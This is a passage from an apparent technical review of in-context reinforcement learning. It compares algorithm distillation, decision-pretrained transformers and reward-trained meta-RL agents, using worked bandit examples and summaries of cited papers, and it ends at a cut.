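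In another test, the researchers filled the context with records from different points in the source's training, from almost random to almost expert play. Expert Distillation improved a little and then stayed at roughly the level of the record it was given. AD improved every starting policy until it was nearly optimal, and did so faster when the starting policy was better. AD had evidently learned to predict improvement as well as to continue a policy.

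As expected, in-context learning depended on the length of the context: the first signs appeared at about one episode, and near-optimal learning required two to four episodes.

AD also needed many training tasks. In Key-to-Door, networks trained on 1, 9 or 18 tasks learned nothing in context on new tasks, and those trained on 37 to 151 tasks learned a little. The best networks trained on 1,212 and 2,424 tasks, about 18 and 37 per cent of all possible tasks. This result doesn't settle how much of what AD learns is about the algorithm and how much is about the tasks. A network learning only a general rule for improvement might need fewer tasks, because each history contains many episodes of that rule at work. But a network trained on few tasks can also memorise them instead of learning the rule.

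### What an ideal copy contains

Lin, Bai and Mei (2024), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, put AD and DPT into one framework. A *context algorithm* collects the histories, and an *expert algorithm* supplies the label at each step. The expert may know things that the network does not, such as the identity of the task or the rest of the history. The derivation for DPT carries over. For a history h that ends in the current state, the loss is lowest when the network outputs the average of the expert's probabilities over everything that h leaves open:

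M(a | h) = E[expert's probability of a | h].

In AD, the expert is the source algorithm, and its probabilities depend only on h. The average therefore runs over identical numbers, and

M(a | h) = source(a | h).

In DPT, the expert's action depends on the task, so the network outputs the expert's action probabilities averaged over the posterior on tasks. In a bandit, sampling from this average is Thompson sampling. The probabilities of the training tasks therefore affect DPT's output through its labels, whereas in AD they cancel out.

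In the two-arm example, how often the network pulls arm B depends on its training label. Arm A has given a reward twice and B is untried. If all reward rates are uniformly distributed, an ideal DPT pulls B with probability 0.25. An ideal AD network never pulls B if its source was greedy, pulls it half the time if its source chose at random, and pulls it with probability 0.25 if its source was a Thompson sampler with uniform priors.

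Now suppose the researchers change the training tasks so that B's reward rate is always 0.9. A's rate is below 0.9 with probability 0.9³, so an ideal DPT pulls B with probability 0.73. An AD network trained on the same Thompson sampler still pulls B with probability 0.25, because the sampler still uses the prior that a programmer gave it. The AD network is a posterior sampler in both cases, but it inherits that prior. For the same reason, an ideal AD network could only have matched the Thompson sampler in Lee and colleagues' linear bandits, where DPT did much better.

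### What a short context leaves open

The equality M = source holds only if the network sees everything that the source used. If the context contains only the most recent steps, the ideal output becomes

M(a | recent) = Σ P(earlier | recent) × source(a | earlier, recent),

where the sum runs over all the earlier histories that might have preceded the recent steps. The network must therefore infer how far the source has got.

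Suppose that the context holds two pulls of A, both rewarded, and that the source is the Thompson sampler. If those two pulls are the whole history, the source pulls B with probability 0.25. If they come at the end of a long run in which B did badly, the probability may be 0.01. If the training stretches with this context are split evenly between these two cases, the network's ideal output for B is 0.13. After only two such pulls in a new task, the network would then explore about half as often as its source. The ideal output again depends on the training tasks, because long runs on A are more common in tasks where A is good.

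In the Dark environments, the source algorithm was A3C, which chose actions with a network whose weights depended on their random starting values, all the earlier episodes and the experience of 99 other actors. AD's context contained only a few episodes from one actor, so its ideal output was an average of the action probabilities over the many possible states of A3C's network, weighted by how likely each state was given those episodes.

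This is also why AD learned from less data than its source. Laskin and colleagues saved each actor's history separately, but the 100 actors shared a policy that improved on all their experience. In each history, the policy therefore improves much faster than one actor's experience would allow, and AD was trained to match that pace. To check this explanation, the researchers ran a single-actor A3C for 2,000 episodes on each of 2,048 Key-to-Door tasks and kept only every tenth episode. AD trained on these thinned histories learned much faster than the A3C agent that produced them.

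The gain in efficiency is hard to explain if AD copies A3C's method of learning. In a new room, AD has only one actor's experience, and A3C's updates on that experience alone would not improve the policy so quickly. The network probably makes up for the missing experience with what it has learned about the tasks. A new A3C agent starts without the information that a room contains one fixed goal, but the 2,000 training histories all end with agents that head for a single square. A network trained on them could go back to a square after a single reward there. It would be inferring the task and then behaving as A3C does at the end of training on such a task. The Dark Room results fit this explanation at least as well as they fit literal copying.

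### The bandit with odd and even arms

UCB in a bandit is a better test of copying, because it chooses an arm using only each arm's pull count and average reward. Laskin and colleagues trained AD on UCB's histories in a bandit with ten arms and 100 pulls. 95 per cent of the time, reward favoured the odd-numbered arms in training and the even-numbered arms in the test. They scored each agent on a scale where random play is 0 and UCB is 1.

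On bandits like those in training, AD and RL² both learned reliably, while Expert Distillation did only somewhat better than chance. When the even arms became the good ones, AD performed nearly as well as UCB, but the other two did not learn to solve the task. Replacing RL²'s recurrent network with a transformer generally did not help.

Suppose the best arm is odd-numbered in 95 per cent of the training tasks. Learning this pattern would not help a network predict UCB's actions, because UCB chooses the same arm after the same rewards whichever arms are likely to be good. An agent trained on total reward would get more reward by trying the odd arms first. DPT would learn the same preference from its labels, and an ideal DPT with an empty context would pick an odd arm 95 per cent of the time.

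UCB settles on a good arm, so most of its later pulls in training were of odd arms. A network could often have predicted these pulls without using the rewards, but a network that did so would have failed the test. AD's high score therefore shows that its choices depended on the rewards.

Inference with a learned prior can still succeed here. Suppose one arm gives a reward with probability 0.9 and each of the other nine with probability 0.1, and that the good arm was odd-numbered in 95 per cent of the training tasks. The prior probability of being the good arm is then 0.19 for each odd arm and 0.01 for each even arm. Each failed pull divides an arm's odds of being the good one by nine. After two failed pulls of every odd arm, the probability that the good arm is even has risen from 0.05 to 0.81. An exact posterior sampler would therefore need only a modest part of the 100 pulls to recover,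 while UCB needs ten pulls to try every arm once.

So RL² probably failed because its training was imperfect. A network can handle one training task in twenty badly without losing much average reward. If even-numbered arms had *never* been good in training, exact inference would have failed too, because its prior would have ruled them out. A rule without a prior, such as UCB, does not have this weakness.

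Lin and colleagues compared the two kinds of label most directly. They trained transformers of the same design on 100,000 histories from five-armed bandits with rewards of 0 or 1. When the labels were UCB's actions, the transformer's regret curve coincided with UCB's. When the labels were the optimal arms, it followed the curve of Thompson sampling, which did worse than UCB in these bandits. This is good evidence that the label determines which algorithm the network resembles, although two algorithms can have the same regret and still choose differently after some histories.

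In their early experiments, Lin and colleagues found that the transformers did not generalise well to different reward distributions or to longer runs. So although AD's success with the even arms shows that a copied algorithm can still work after one particular change, we can't assume it will work after others.

### A bound on the copying error

Lin and colleagues also proved a bound on how much the trained network's total reward can differ from the ideal network's. With rewards between −1 and 1, n training histories and T steps, the difference is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most of order

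T² √R [√(log(N T/δ)/n) + √ε].

N measures how many different algorithms the network can represent, up to small differences. The larger N is, the more data it takes to pick out the right one. The term ε measures how far the best available network falls short of the ideal. The distribution ratio R compares the histories that the ideal network would produce with those in the training data, and it equals 1 if they have the same distribution.

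AD has an advantage here because the ideal network behaves exactly like the algorithm that produced the data, so R is 1. In DPT, the contexts can come from an algorithm that behaves quite differently from the ideal network. If that algorithm chooses uniformly among five arms for 200 pulls, R could be as large as 5²⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴⁰. Generating half of the contexts with Thompson sampling fixes this. Every history is then at least half as likely in the training data as in Thompson sampling's own runs, so R is at most 2.

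Lin and colleagues tried several such mixtures. Regret increased as the share of Thompson sampling in the contexts fell, consistent with the bound. But even the network trained only on random contexts followed Thompson sampling for about the first 30 pulls. Regret therefore does depend on R, but much less than in the worst case.

The bound doesn't explain why copying works with the amounts of data researchers use. In their linear bandit experiment, Lin and colleagues trained a network on LinUCB's actions with T = 200, ten arms and five features. With constants and logarithms left out, their bound would require more than 10²¹ training histories to guarantee a difference below 1. They used 100,000, and the network performed about as well as LinUCB.

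The bound also means that an ideal copy learns no better than its source, however many histories it trains on. AD could still learn faster than A3C because its training histories were thinned or came from one actor among many, so they left out some of the experience A3C had learned from.

### What a transformer can represent

The bound is useful only if some setting of the weights comes close to the ideal, so that ε is small. Lin and colleagues proved that such a setting exists for three algorithms by constructing the weights by hand.

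LinUCB uses ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large coefficients) to estimate how much each feature contributes to reward, and adds a bonus for uncertain arms. In the construction, the transformer's layers perform successive steps of accelerated gradient descent on the regression problem. On the order of √T layers are enough, while ordinary gradient descent would need more. Thompson sampling for the same bandits also needs the spread of the posterior in every direction, so its construction computes a matrix square root, again with about √T layers.

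The third algorithm, UCB-VI, handles decision processes with several steps. It estimates the dynamics from the history, adds bonuses for poorly explored actions and plans backwards from the last step of the episode. The construction has 2H + 8 layers for episodes of H steps, and the number of values it stores at each position grows as HS²A for S states and A actions. For Laskin and colleagues' Dark Room, this would mean 48 layers and, up to a constant factor, about 650,000 values per position. Their AD network had 4 layers and 64 values per position, so it was too small to contain anything like this construction, though it may have used a much more compact method.

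An existence proof does not show that training would find such weights. Lin and colleagues' bound partly addresses this, because it applies to the network that best fits the training data, but neither result shows that gradient descent reaches that network. Even if it does, the match holds only on average over the training distribution, while the constructed weights can match LinUCB or UCB-VI on every history the theorems cover.

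### Weights that carry out a learning update

Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, prove a result about training itself. They study SARSA, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state as a weighted sum of features, w·φ. After each step, SARSA compares its estimate with the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next step. The difference is called the temporal-difference (TD) error,

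δ = r + γ w·φ′ − w·φ,

where φ′ contains the features of the next state and action and γ is the discount factor. SARSA then adds αδφ to w, where α is the step size. Suppose that w = (0.5, 0.2), and that a step leads from feature 1 to feature 2 with a reward of 1. With γ = 0.5 and α = 0.2, the TD error is 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.6, and the first weight rises by 0.12 to 0.62.

A single attention layer can do this for a batch of steps. Its input has one column for each step, containing φ, γφ′ and r, and a final column containing w. Attention computes a score for each step's column that depends on the final column, multiplies the column's contribution by that score and adds up the results. Liang and Lai's weights make the score equal to δ and the contribution equal to αφ. The layer therefore adds the average of αδφ to w, which is exactly SARSA's update on the batch. Liang and Lai give a similar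 construction for actor-critic methods, which update a policy together with an estimate of how good its states are.

Liang and Lai train the layer by penalising the squared difference between its output and the w that SARSA would have computed. They prove that the weights converge to a correct solution at an exponential rate if training starts close enough to one and the training tasks are varied enough that every part of the update affects the loss. They describe this as the first convergence guarantee for in-context reinforcement learning.

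The guarantee is narrow, and they state several of its limits themselves. It applies only near a correct solution. It assumes that training flows continuously down the average loss, without the noise and finite steps of real training. It also assumes linear attention, without the softmax function that ordinary transformers use to turn scores into positive weights that sum to 1.

In Liang and Lai's experiments, training achieved more than the theorem guarantees. They set the irrelevant blocks of weights to zero, gave the others small random values and trained on 5,000 random decision processes with nine states and four actions. The learned weights matched the construction almost perfectly, with a cosine similarity of 1.000. On 100 new decision processes, the layer's returns closely followed SARSA's and approached those of an optimal policy. It also matched SARSA on a cliff-walking task unlike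 any in its training.

A layer that performs SARSA does not represent a posterior. Its exploration comes from a separate rule that picks a random action 10 per cent of the time, regardless of the history. Liang and Lai's result is therefore the clearest example of a trained network that learns in context without posterior sampling.

Liang and Lai's setup differs considerably from AD, however. They give the layer the current w as an input, train it on the correct new w and use ordinary code to turn the result into actions. AD receives only observations, actions and rewards, and must compute any such quantities itself. This difference matters in practice. The actor-critic layer also received a precomputed term for the direction in which to change the policy, and when Liang and Lai replaced this term with raw features, training no longer recovered the exact update. With nonlinear attention,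 a two-head layer using ReLU (which sets negative scores to zero) matched SARSA, but single-head layers with ReLU or softmax did not.

Other theoretical work studies policy evaluation, or predicting how much reward a fixed policy will earn, in networks that were not trained to imitate an algorithm. *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that trained three-layer softmax transformers gave value estimates similar to those of temporal difference (TD) learning, which corrects its predictions with the TD error. Xie, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought*, prove that a single linear-attention layer can repeat the TD update by writing each new estimate of w into its own context. The error shrinks by a constant factor with each repetition until it reaches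 a floor that depends on how much experience the context contains.

*Beyond Linear Attention* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends this work to softmax attention. In its construction, every layer performs one update, which weights each past step in proportion to how similar its state is to the state in question. Both 2026 papers on policy evaluation prove that their hand-built weights are a global minimum of a training loss that rewards good predictions. This is a stronger reason to expect such weights than their existence alone, but it does not prove that training will reach them.

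These networks are particularly interesting because their training data contains no learning algorithm to copy. Xie, Chandra and colleagues observe that it is "less surprising" if the computation of a network trained by imitation resembles the algorithm it imitates. They group DPT with AD, which blurs an important difference, because DPT's labels come from the solution to the task, not from an algorithm that is learning it. Their results show that a TD update can emerge as the best solution to a prediction problem. But networks that only evaluate a policy never choose an action, so we cannot infer from these results how a network would explore if its training rewarded it for acting well.

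## Third view: training on total reward leads towards Bayes-optimal play

On the third view, training a network on its own total reward leads it towards the Bayes-optimal policy, which can differ sharply from posterior sampling. The network has no optimal actions to predict or learning algorithm to imitate, so it has to learn its own way of exploring, and training favours the ways that yield the most reward over its whole time in a task. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) and *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) both trained recurrent networks this way.

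### Scoring a whole series of episodes

In RL², the researchers

1. draw a task from the training distribution,
2. let the network play a fixed number of episodes in it, keeping its memory from one episode to the next,
3. add up the reward from all these episodes,
4. use an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm to adjust the weights towards higher totals,
5. clear the memory and draw another task.

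At each step the network receives the current state, its last action, the resulting reward and a signal marking the end of an episode. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward from their network's input, it performed at chance on all their bandit tasks.

The total reward covers every episode, so an action that earns nothing now can still raise the total by leading to better actions later. In a maze, time spent finding the exit in the first episode saves time in later ones. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 survey, calls this pressure to explore implicit because the objective contains only reward.

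### Why the optimum is the Bayes-optimal policy

Training runs that have reached the same history come from different tasks in proportion to those tasks' posterior probabilities, for the reason given in the derivation for DPT. The network receives the same input in all of these runs, so it must respond in the same way. An action's average reward across them is its expected reward under the posterior, so the best response on the last step is the action with the highest expected reward. One step earlier, the best response maximises the expected reward of that step plus what the best last action will then earn. Repeating this argument back to the first step gives the Bayes-optimal policy.

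For a bandit, let b be the agent's belief, meaning its posterior over tasks, and let n be the number of pulls left. The value of pulling arm a is

Q(a | b, n) = m(a, b) + E[max Q(a′ | b′, n − 1)],

where m(a, b) is the arm's expected reward under b, b′ is the belief after the result of the pull, and the maximum runs over the next arm a′. The expectation averages over the possible results, and Q is 0 when no pulls are left. The second term counts what the pull will teach.

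For a Markov decision process, the same recursion runs over pairs of the agent's current state and its belief. *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer encoder-decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this construction, the Bayes-adaptive MDP, as adding the belief to the state space. Because the agent knows its own belief, this turns the unknown task into a known but much larger one. Wang and colleagues note that computing the optimal strategy is intractable for all but a few kinds of bandit. Training on total reward avoids this computation by searching for good policies directly.

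### Pulls left and the two arms

Suppose that arm A has given a reward on both of its pulls, arm B is untried and one pull is left. A's expected reward is 0.75 and B's is 0.5, so the Bayes-optimal agent picks A. Thompson sampling picks B a quarter of the time, so its expected reward is 0.0625 lower. It still explores on the last pull because its choice depends only on the posterior, which doesn't take into account how many pulls are left.

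A longer future doesn't change the Bayes-optimal choice in this example. When play is endless, the arms are independent and later rewards are discounted, the best policy is to pull the arm with the highest Gittins index, a number computed for each arm from its own record. The two arms started with equal indices and A's has risen with each reward, so the agent stays with A.

The Bayes-optimal agent does explore when the known alternative is less attractive. Suppose it knows that A pays with probability 0.6 and has never tried B. With two pulls left, staying with A earns 1.2 on average. Trying B first earns an average of 0.5 on that pull, then 0.667 from B if it paid or 0.6 from A if it didn't, for a total of about 1.13. With three pulls left, the totals are 1.80 for A and 1.78 for trying B first. With four, they are 2.40 and 2.43. The agent therefore tries B only if it has at least four pulls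 left. Thompson sampling pulls B with probability 0.4 regardless of how many pulls are left.

### An action that only gives information

In a second task, one of ten arms gives a reward of 1 on every pull and the other nine give 0. An eleventh action also gives 0, but it reveals which arm is rewarded. An agent that already knew the rewarded arm would never take the eleventh action. A posterior sampler always acts as though the task it has drawn were the true one, so it never takes that action either. It tries the arms in random order until it finds the rewarded one, wasting between zero and nine pulls, or 4.5 on average.

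If at least two pulls are left, the Bayes-optimal agent takes the eleventh action first and so wastes exactly one pull. With two pulls left, it earns 1, while guessing earns 0.3 on average. With a hundred left, it earns 99, while guessing earns 95.5 on average.

More training data would not help DPT here. The eleventh action is not optimal in any task, so it never appears as a label, and an ideal DPT gives it zero probability in every context. If a random policy had taken that action while collecting the context, an ideal DPT would use the result to choose the right arm immediately, but it would never take the action itself to get that information.

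This weakness of Thompson sampling was known before anyone trained networks to explore. *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling* (2014) gives simple examples in which Thompson sampling does far worse than a rule that accounts for how much an observation reveals about the optimal action.

Wang and colleagues tested a trained network on a similar task. One of ten arms gave a reward of 5 and the other nine gave 1. An eleventh arm gave a tenth of the good arm's number, so a reward of 0.3 meant that arm 3 was the good one. Each run lasted five pulls. The trained network pulled the eleventh arm first, even though its expected reward was only 0.55, against 1.4 for each of the others. It then pulled the good arm for the rest of the run. This strategy earns 20.55 on average, while an exact posterior sampler earns 11. Thompson sampling with the correct prior searched the arms one by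 one, as expected. In this task, then, the network had learned a strategy that posterior sampling cannot produce.

### Returns compared with exact algorithms

Duan and colleagues ran a broader comparison on bandits whose arms gave a reward of 0 or 1, with rates drawn uniformly. They supplied Thompson sampling and the Gittins rule with the correct prior. These are some of the average total rewards over 1,000 bandits:

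| Arms | Pulls | Greedy | Thompson sampling | Gittins rule | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 6.6 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 50 | 100 | 78.0 | 64.5 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 5 | 500 | 380.6 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 50 | 500 | 402.8 | 427.2 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

In the short runs, RL² earned clearly more than Thompson sampling, which samples from the exact posterior. With 50 arms and 100 pulls, Thompson sampling did worse than even the greedy rule, because it kept trying new arms when there was little time left to benefit from them. But the ten-pull result is weak evidence of Bayes-optimal play, since greedy play did nearly as well. The Gittins rule also only approximates Bayes-optimal play here, because it is guaranteed to be optimal for endless discounted play and these runs had a fixed length.

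The largest shortfall came with 50 arms and 500 pulls. To find the cause, Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to predict the choices of the Gittins rule. This network earned as much as the rule. The network could therefore represent a good enough policy, but the reinforcement learning had failed to find it.

The results in randomly generated MDPs were similar. Over 10 episodes, RL² earned 156.2, compared with 138.1 for PSRL, the episodic version of posterior sampling. Over 100 episodes, PSRL was slightly ahead, with 1,939.5 to RL²'s 1,913.7. Duan and colleagues suggest that RL² learned to stop exploring sooner when it had too few episodes to estimate the dynamics well, and that long runs made it harder to train.

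*VariBAD* (2019) compares a trained agent with exact Bayes-optimal play in a grid with a hidden goal. In this grid, a posterior sampler picks one possible goal square and heads for it, while a Bayes-optimal agent plans a route that checks many squares. VariBAD's agent, which learns an explicit summary of its uncertainty about the task, closely matched the Bayes-optimal returns. From the third episode, it did as well as an agent given the goal's location.

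The optimal strategy depends on the training tasks, and so did the strategies the networks learned. Wang and colleagues trained some networks on pairs of arms whose rates always summed to 1, such as 0.25 and 0.75. Pulling either arm in such a pair gives the same information, so the Bayes-optimal agent never needs to pull the arm it believes is worse. These networks did about as well as the Gittins rule on these bandits, but when the arms were independent, they did worse than networks trained on independent arms. RL²'s failure when the good arms changed from odd to even is another example of this dependence.

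### One theory for two kinds of training

Four years before DPT, *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) derived both posterior sampling and Bayes-optimal play from the same account of training, with only the training signal differing between the two.

The ideal network is a Thompson sampler if it is trained on log-loss against the actions of an expert who knows the task, and Bayes-optimal if it is trained on total reward. Ortega and colleagues state that Thompson samplers are optimal for the first objective but not for the second. The first and third views are therefore compatible as claims about ideal networks. They conflict only over what a given network does, and its training objective is good evidence about that.

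Ortega and colleagues also claimed that, to act optimally, the network must remember a sufficient statistic of its history, such as the numbers of heads and tails for a coin with an unknown bias. They trained a small recurrent network to predict coin tosses and plotted its memory states in two dimensions. The states formed a lattice much like the diagram of possible counts. But the training objective doesn't force the network to discard irrelevant details, such as the order of the tosses, and Ortega and colleagues warn that in practice it often keeps them.

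### Mikulik and colleagues' comparison of behaviour and memory

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested this theory in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, using 14 kinds of task for which they could compute the optimal solution. In ten, the network predicted the next observation in a sequence, such as a coin toss or a draw from a normal distribution. The other four were two-armed bandits. They trained ten recurrent networks on each kind of task, and each run had 20 steps.

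For the prediction tasks, they compared the network's probabilities with the Bayesian ones at every step. For the bandits, they compared total rewards, because several different policies can be optimal. By these measures, the trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the Bayes-optimal agents. Training runs differed early on but converged to the same behaviour.

To compare memory, Mikulik and colleagues tested whether one agent could simulate the other. They fed the same history to both and trained a small network to translate the recurrent network's memory state into the Bayes-optimal agent's statistics, such as success and failure counts. They then checked whether the translated state was close to the correct one, and whether the Bayes-optimal agent, starting from the translated state, produced the same output as the recurrent network. They repeated the procedure in the other direction.

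The Bayes-optimal agent simulated the trained networks very well, but the reverse simulation was not always accurate. Mikulik and colleagues think that the networks stored more information than they needed. For example, a network might be in one state after heads–tails–heads and another after tails–heads–heads. Both states can be translated into the same counts of heads and tails, but those counts can't determine which state to restore.

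Closeness of states is weak evidence by itself, and the match in outputs is more informative. Even untrained networks often scored well on closeness of states, probably because a large random network has a different memory state for almost every history, and a translator can recover the counts from that state.

The bandit results are also consistent with policies other than the Bayes-optimal one. A Thompson sampler stores the same counts, so finding them in the network's memory cannot show which rule the network applies to them. The evidence for the rule is total reward, which can be nearly the same for two policies that make different choices. Mikulik and colleagues' title is therefore somewhat stronger than their evidence on decisions, though their evidence on predictions is very good.

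*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) extended the simulation test to harder tasks. One is the Tiger problem, in which one of two doors hides a treasure with a reward of 10 and the other hides a tiger with a penalty of 100. The agent can listen for a noisy clue, at a penalty of 1. Listening is never optimal for an agent that knows where the tiger is, so a posterior sampler opens a door at once and loses 45 on average.

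Kuo and colleagues compared plain RL² with a recurrent network that also learned to predict its next observation and reward. The predictive network's memory was closer to the Bayes-optimal beliefs, even in tasks where both networks played optimally. In difficult tasks that required the agent to seek information, only the predictive network learned the optimal policy. One such task was a version of Wang and colleagues' eleven-armed bandit. Wang and colleagues had made learning easier by giving each possible reward its own input, but Kuo and colleagues did not. The Bayes-optimal policy is the same in both versions, so whether training reaches it can depend on how the reward is encoded.

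### Transformers and larger task distributions

All the networks in these comparisons were recurrent, but the argument about the optimum also applies to other networks that can use the whole history. A transformer reads the history from its context instead of compressing it into a memory state. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) notes that researchers now use transformers more often for this kind of training. *METTA* (2026) lists three such systems: TrMRL (2022), AMAGO (2024) and ECET (2025).

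AdA, a transformer agent that DeepMind describes in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), may still be the largest published example with a detailed account of its task space. The researchers trained it with a version of RL² in a simulated world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks, and it adapted to new tasks about as quickly as trained human players. Its success shows that the training method scales, but not how close the agent came to the Bayes-optimal policy, which nobody can compute for a world of this size. An automated curriculum selected the training tasks, so the agent's effective prior would reflect that selection.

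Transformers have passed the prediction half of Mikulik and colleagues' test in at least one setting. In the regression problems of *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025), a transformer with enough training matched the Bayesian predictions almost exactly. Nobody seems to have published the other half of the test for transformers, which would compare their decisions and internal states with those of a Bayes-optimal agent.

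The closest work on decisions is *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (Russo, Welch and Pacchiano, 2025). It trains one transformer to output the posterior over hypotheses, such as which arm is best, using the same kind of loss as DPT. A second transformer learns by reinforcement learning which observations to collect. When the number of observations is fixed, the second transformer is rewarded only at the end, and the reward equals the highest posterior probability that the first transformer assigns to any hypothesis. The paper proves that the ideal pair maximises the chance of a correct answer. In experiments, the method was competitive with algorithms designed for such problems. This is good evidence that transformers can learn to seek information. However, the goal here is to identify the best arm, and an agent that maximises total reward would often stop investigating sooner.

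Recent work applies the same idea to language models that act over several turns. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) explains that in most navigation tasks the best strategy is to look for the target in the first episode and go straight to it in the second. *MAGE* (2026) trains a language model over a series of episodes against the same opponent, with written reflections as its memory, but scores only the final episode.

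That change alters which policy is optimal. In the task with ten arms, an agent scored only on the last of ten pulls would lose nothing by searching arm by arm, so it would have no reason to prefer the revealing action. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) notes that training on average reward produces agents that are indifferent to risk, and describes changes to the training procedure that made agents sensitive to risk and to gaps in their own knowledge. We should therefore expect the Bayes-optimal policy for total reward only when agents are trained on total reward.

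### Observations that would separate the three views

The clearest test is whether and when a network takes the revealing action. An ideal posterior sampler never takes it, while a Bayes-optimal agent takes it first. A network that copies a learning algorithm does what that algorithm would do. For example, a copy of UCB would take the revealing action once, because UCB tries every action, but it might try several others first.

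Another test is to change the number of pulls left while keeping the record of rewards the same. A Bayes-optimal agent with a known arm at 0.6 switches from the untried arm to the known one when three pulls remain, while a posterior sampler chooses each arm with the same probability however many pulls remain. This test is fair only if the end of the run can be predicted from the network's inputs. It could be in Wang and colleagues' experiments, because their networks received the number of the current pull and the runs had a fixed length.

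A single change to the training tasks distinguishes all three views. In the earlier example, where B's rate became 0.9 in every training task, an ideal DPT pulled B more often and a copy of a Thompson sampler did not. A Bayes-optimal agent with the same history and one pull left would switch from never pulling B to always pulling it.

Some features of a transformer's play don't show which strategy it learned or how it was trained. Chen and colleagues derive that, under their assumptions, a transformer's choices in a Bernoulli bandit depend only on each arm's pull count and total reward, but UCB and a Bayes-optimal agent can work from the same counts. Random choices don't identify a posterior sampler either, because many reinforcement-learning algorithms reward some randomness during training. To indicate posterior sampling, the share of pulls that go to B would have to follow the posterior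 from one history to the next. A network can also play almost Bayes-optimally without training on reward, as Duan and colleagues' network did after it was trained to copy the Gittins rule.

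## When past actions count as evidence

A transformer's context contains actions as well as their results, but an action is evidence about the task only if whoever chose it knew something that the context leaves out. For example, a visitor looking for the station learns something from seeing a local turn left at an unmarked fork, but nothing from her own choice to turn left. DPT is equivalent to posterior sampling only if it treats its own earlier actions as if an expert had chosen them during an episode, and learns only from their results once the episode is over.

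### Keeping to one sampled task

A posterior sampler draws its task τ for an episode from P(τ | D), where D is the record of earlier episodes. An observer who saw only its moves could work out which task it had probably drawn. If the sampler took actions a₁, …, aₕ₋₁ in states s₁, …, sₕ₋₁, then by Bayes' rule the probability that it drew τ is

w(τ) ∝ P(τ | D) × π*(a₁ | s₁, τ) × … × π*(aₕ₋₁ | sₕ₋₁, τ).

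The true task's dynamics determine which state follows each action, but they don't depend on which task the sampler drew, so they cancel. The probability that the sampler takes action a next is therefore Σ w(τ) π*(a | sₕ, τ).

In Theorem 1, the changed training adds a list of states and their optimal actions to each input, which teaches the network these probabilities. Because Lee and colleagues choose the states independently of the task, each task occurs in proportion to w(τ) among training examples with the same D and list, and the ideal network outputs the sum above. It never draws a task, but each action it takes rules out the tasks in which that action would have been wrong.

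Suppose a goal lies five steps to the left or right of the start, with equal probability, and nothing along the way shows which side it is on. The ideal network takes its first step left or right with probability 0.5 each. If it goes left, w is 0.5 × 1 for the left goal and 0.5 × 0 for the right one, so it keeps going left and reaches the end in five steps. The probability that the goal is on the left is still 0.5. The weights w describe the sampler's draw, so it would be a mistake to read them as beliefs about the true task.

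An agent that draws a new sample at each step is equally likely to move in either direction from every square. From distance x, its next squared distance from the start is (x + 1)² or (x − 1)², which averages x² + 1. The squared distance therefore grows by 1 per step on average. It equals 25 when the agent reaches an end, so the agent needs 25 steps on average to get there. The DPT that Lee and colleagues ran in their mazes had no list of earlier moves, so an ideal version of it would move in the same random way.

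The penalty is much larger when episodes are short. Russo and colleagues discuss a corridor of this kind with N steps on each side. If an episode lasts exactly N steps, an agent that redraws at every step reaches an end only if all its coin tosses agree. This takes 16 episodes on average when N = 5 and more than 500,000 when N = 20. An agent that draws once per episode always locates the goal in the first episode. They also simulated agents with a vaguer prior, which had to learn the corridor's dynamics as well. Redrawing at every step was less of a handicap there, but it still did worse than drawing once per episode, and the gap grew with the length of the corridor. *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process* (2025) likewise reports that keeping a sampled policy for a suitable interval uses data more efficiently.

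Commitment also has a drawback. The list contains the agent's moves but not the rewards it has received during the episode. If the agent reaches the left end and finds no reward, the ideal network keeps it there until the episode ends, as a posterior sampler would. A Bayes-optimal agent would turn round at once if it had time to reach the other end.

### Contexts from a source that knows no more than the network

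When the episode ends, its records join D. To make sure that the network draws the right conclusions from D, Lee and colleagues impose a condition on the training contexts that they call compliance. Each action may depend on the current state and the earlier records in the context, but not on any other knowledge of the task. The probability that a task τ produces D is a product with two factors for each record:

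P(action | state, earlier records, τ) × P(reward, next state | state, action, τ).

Under compliance, the first factor is the same for every task, so it cancels in Bayes' rule. The choice of actions therefore gives the network no information about the task.

It follows directly that two training sets have the same ideal network if they differ only in how the researchers collected the contexts, and both collection methods are compliant and can produce the same contexts (Proposition 6.4). Suppose the researchers in the earlier example with 1,200 bandits toss a coin to choose the arm for each pull, instead of always pulling arm A. They then see two rewards from A in about 100 bandits rather than 400, but A is still the better arm in about 75 of those, so the ideal output for A stays at 0.75.

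The proposition concerns ideal networks. With limited training, the source of the contexts does matter. Lin and colleagues found that regret rose with the share of random contexts.

An expert who knows the best arm breaks the condition. Suppose that half of the pulls in each two-armed context go to the better arm by design and a coin flip decides each of the rest. The better arm then gets each pull with probability 0.75 and the worse arm with probability 0.25, so every pull of A triples the odds that A is better. After two rewarded pulls of A, those odds are 27:1 instead of the 3:1 implied by the rewards alone, and the ideal network gives B a probability of about 0.04 instead of 0.25. If both pulls had failed, the rewards alone would favour B by 3:1, but the network would still favour A by 3:1 because the two pulls multiply A's odds by nine.

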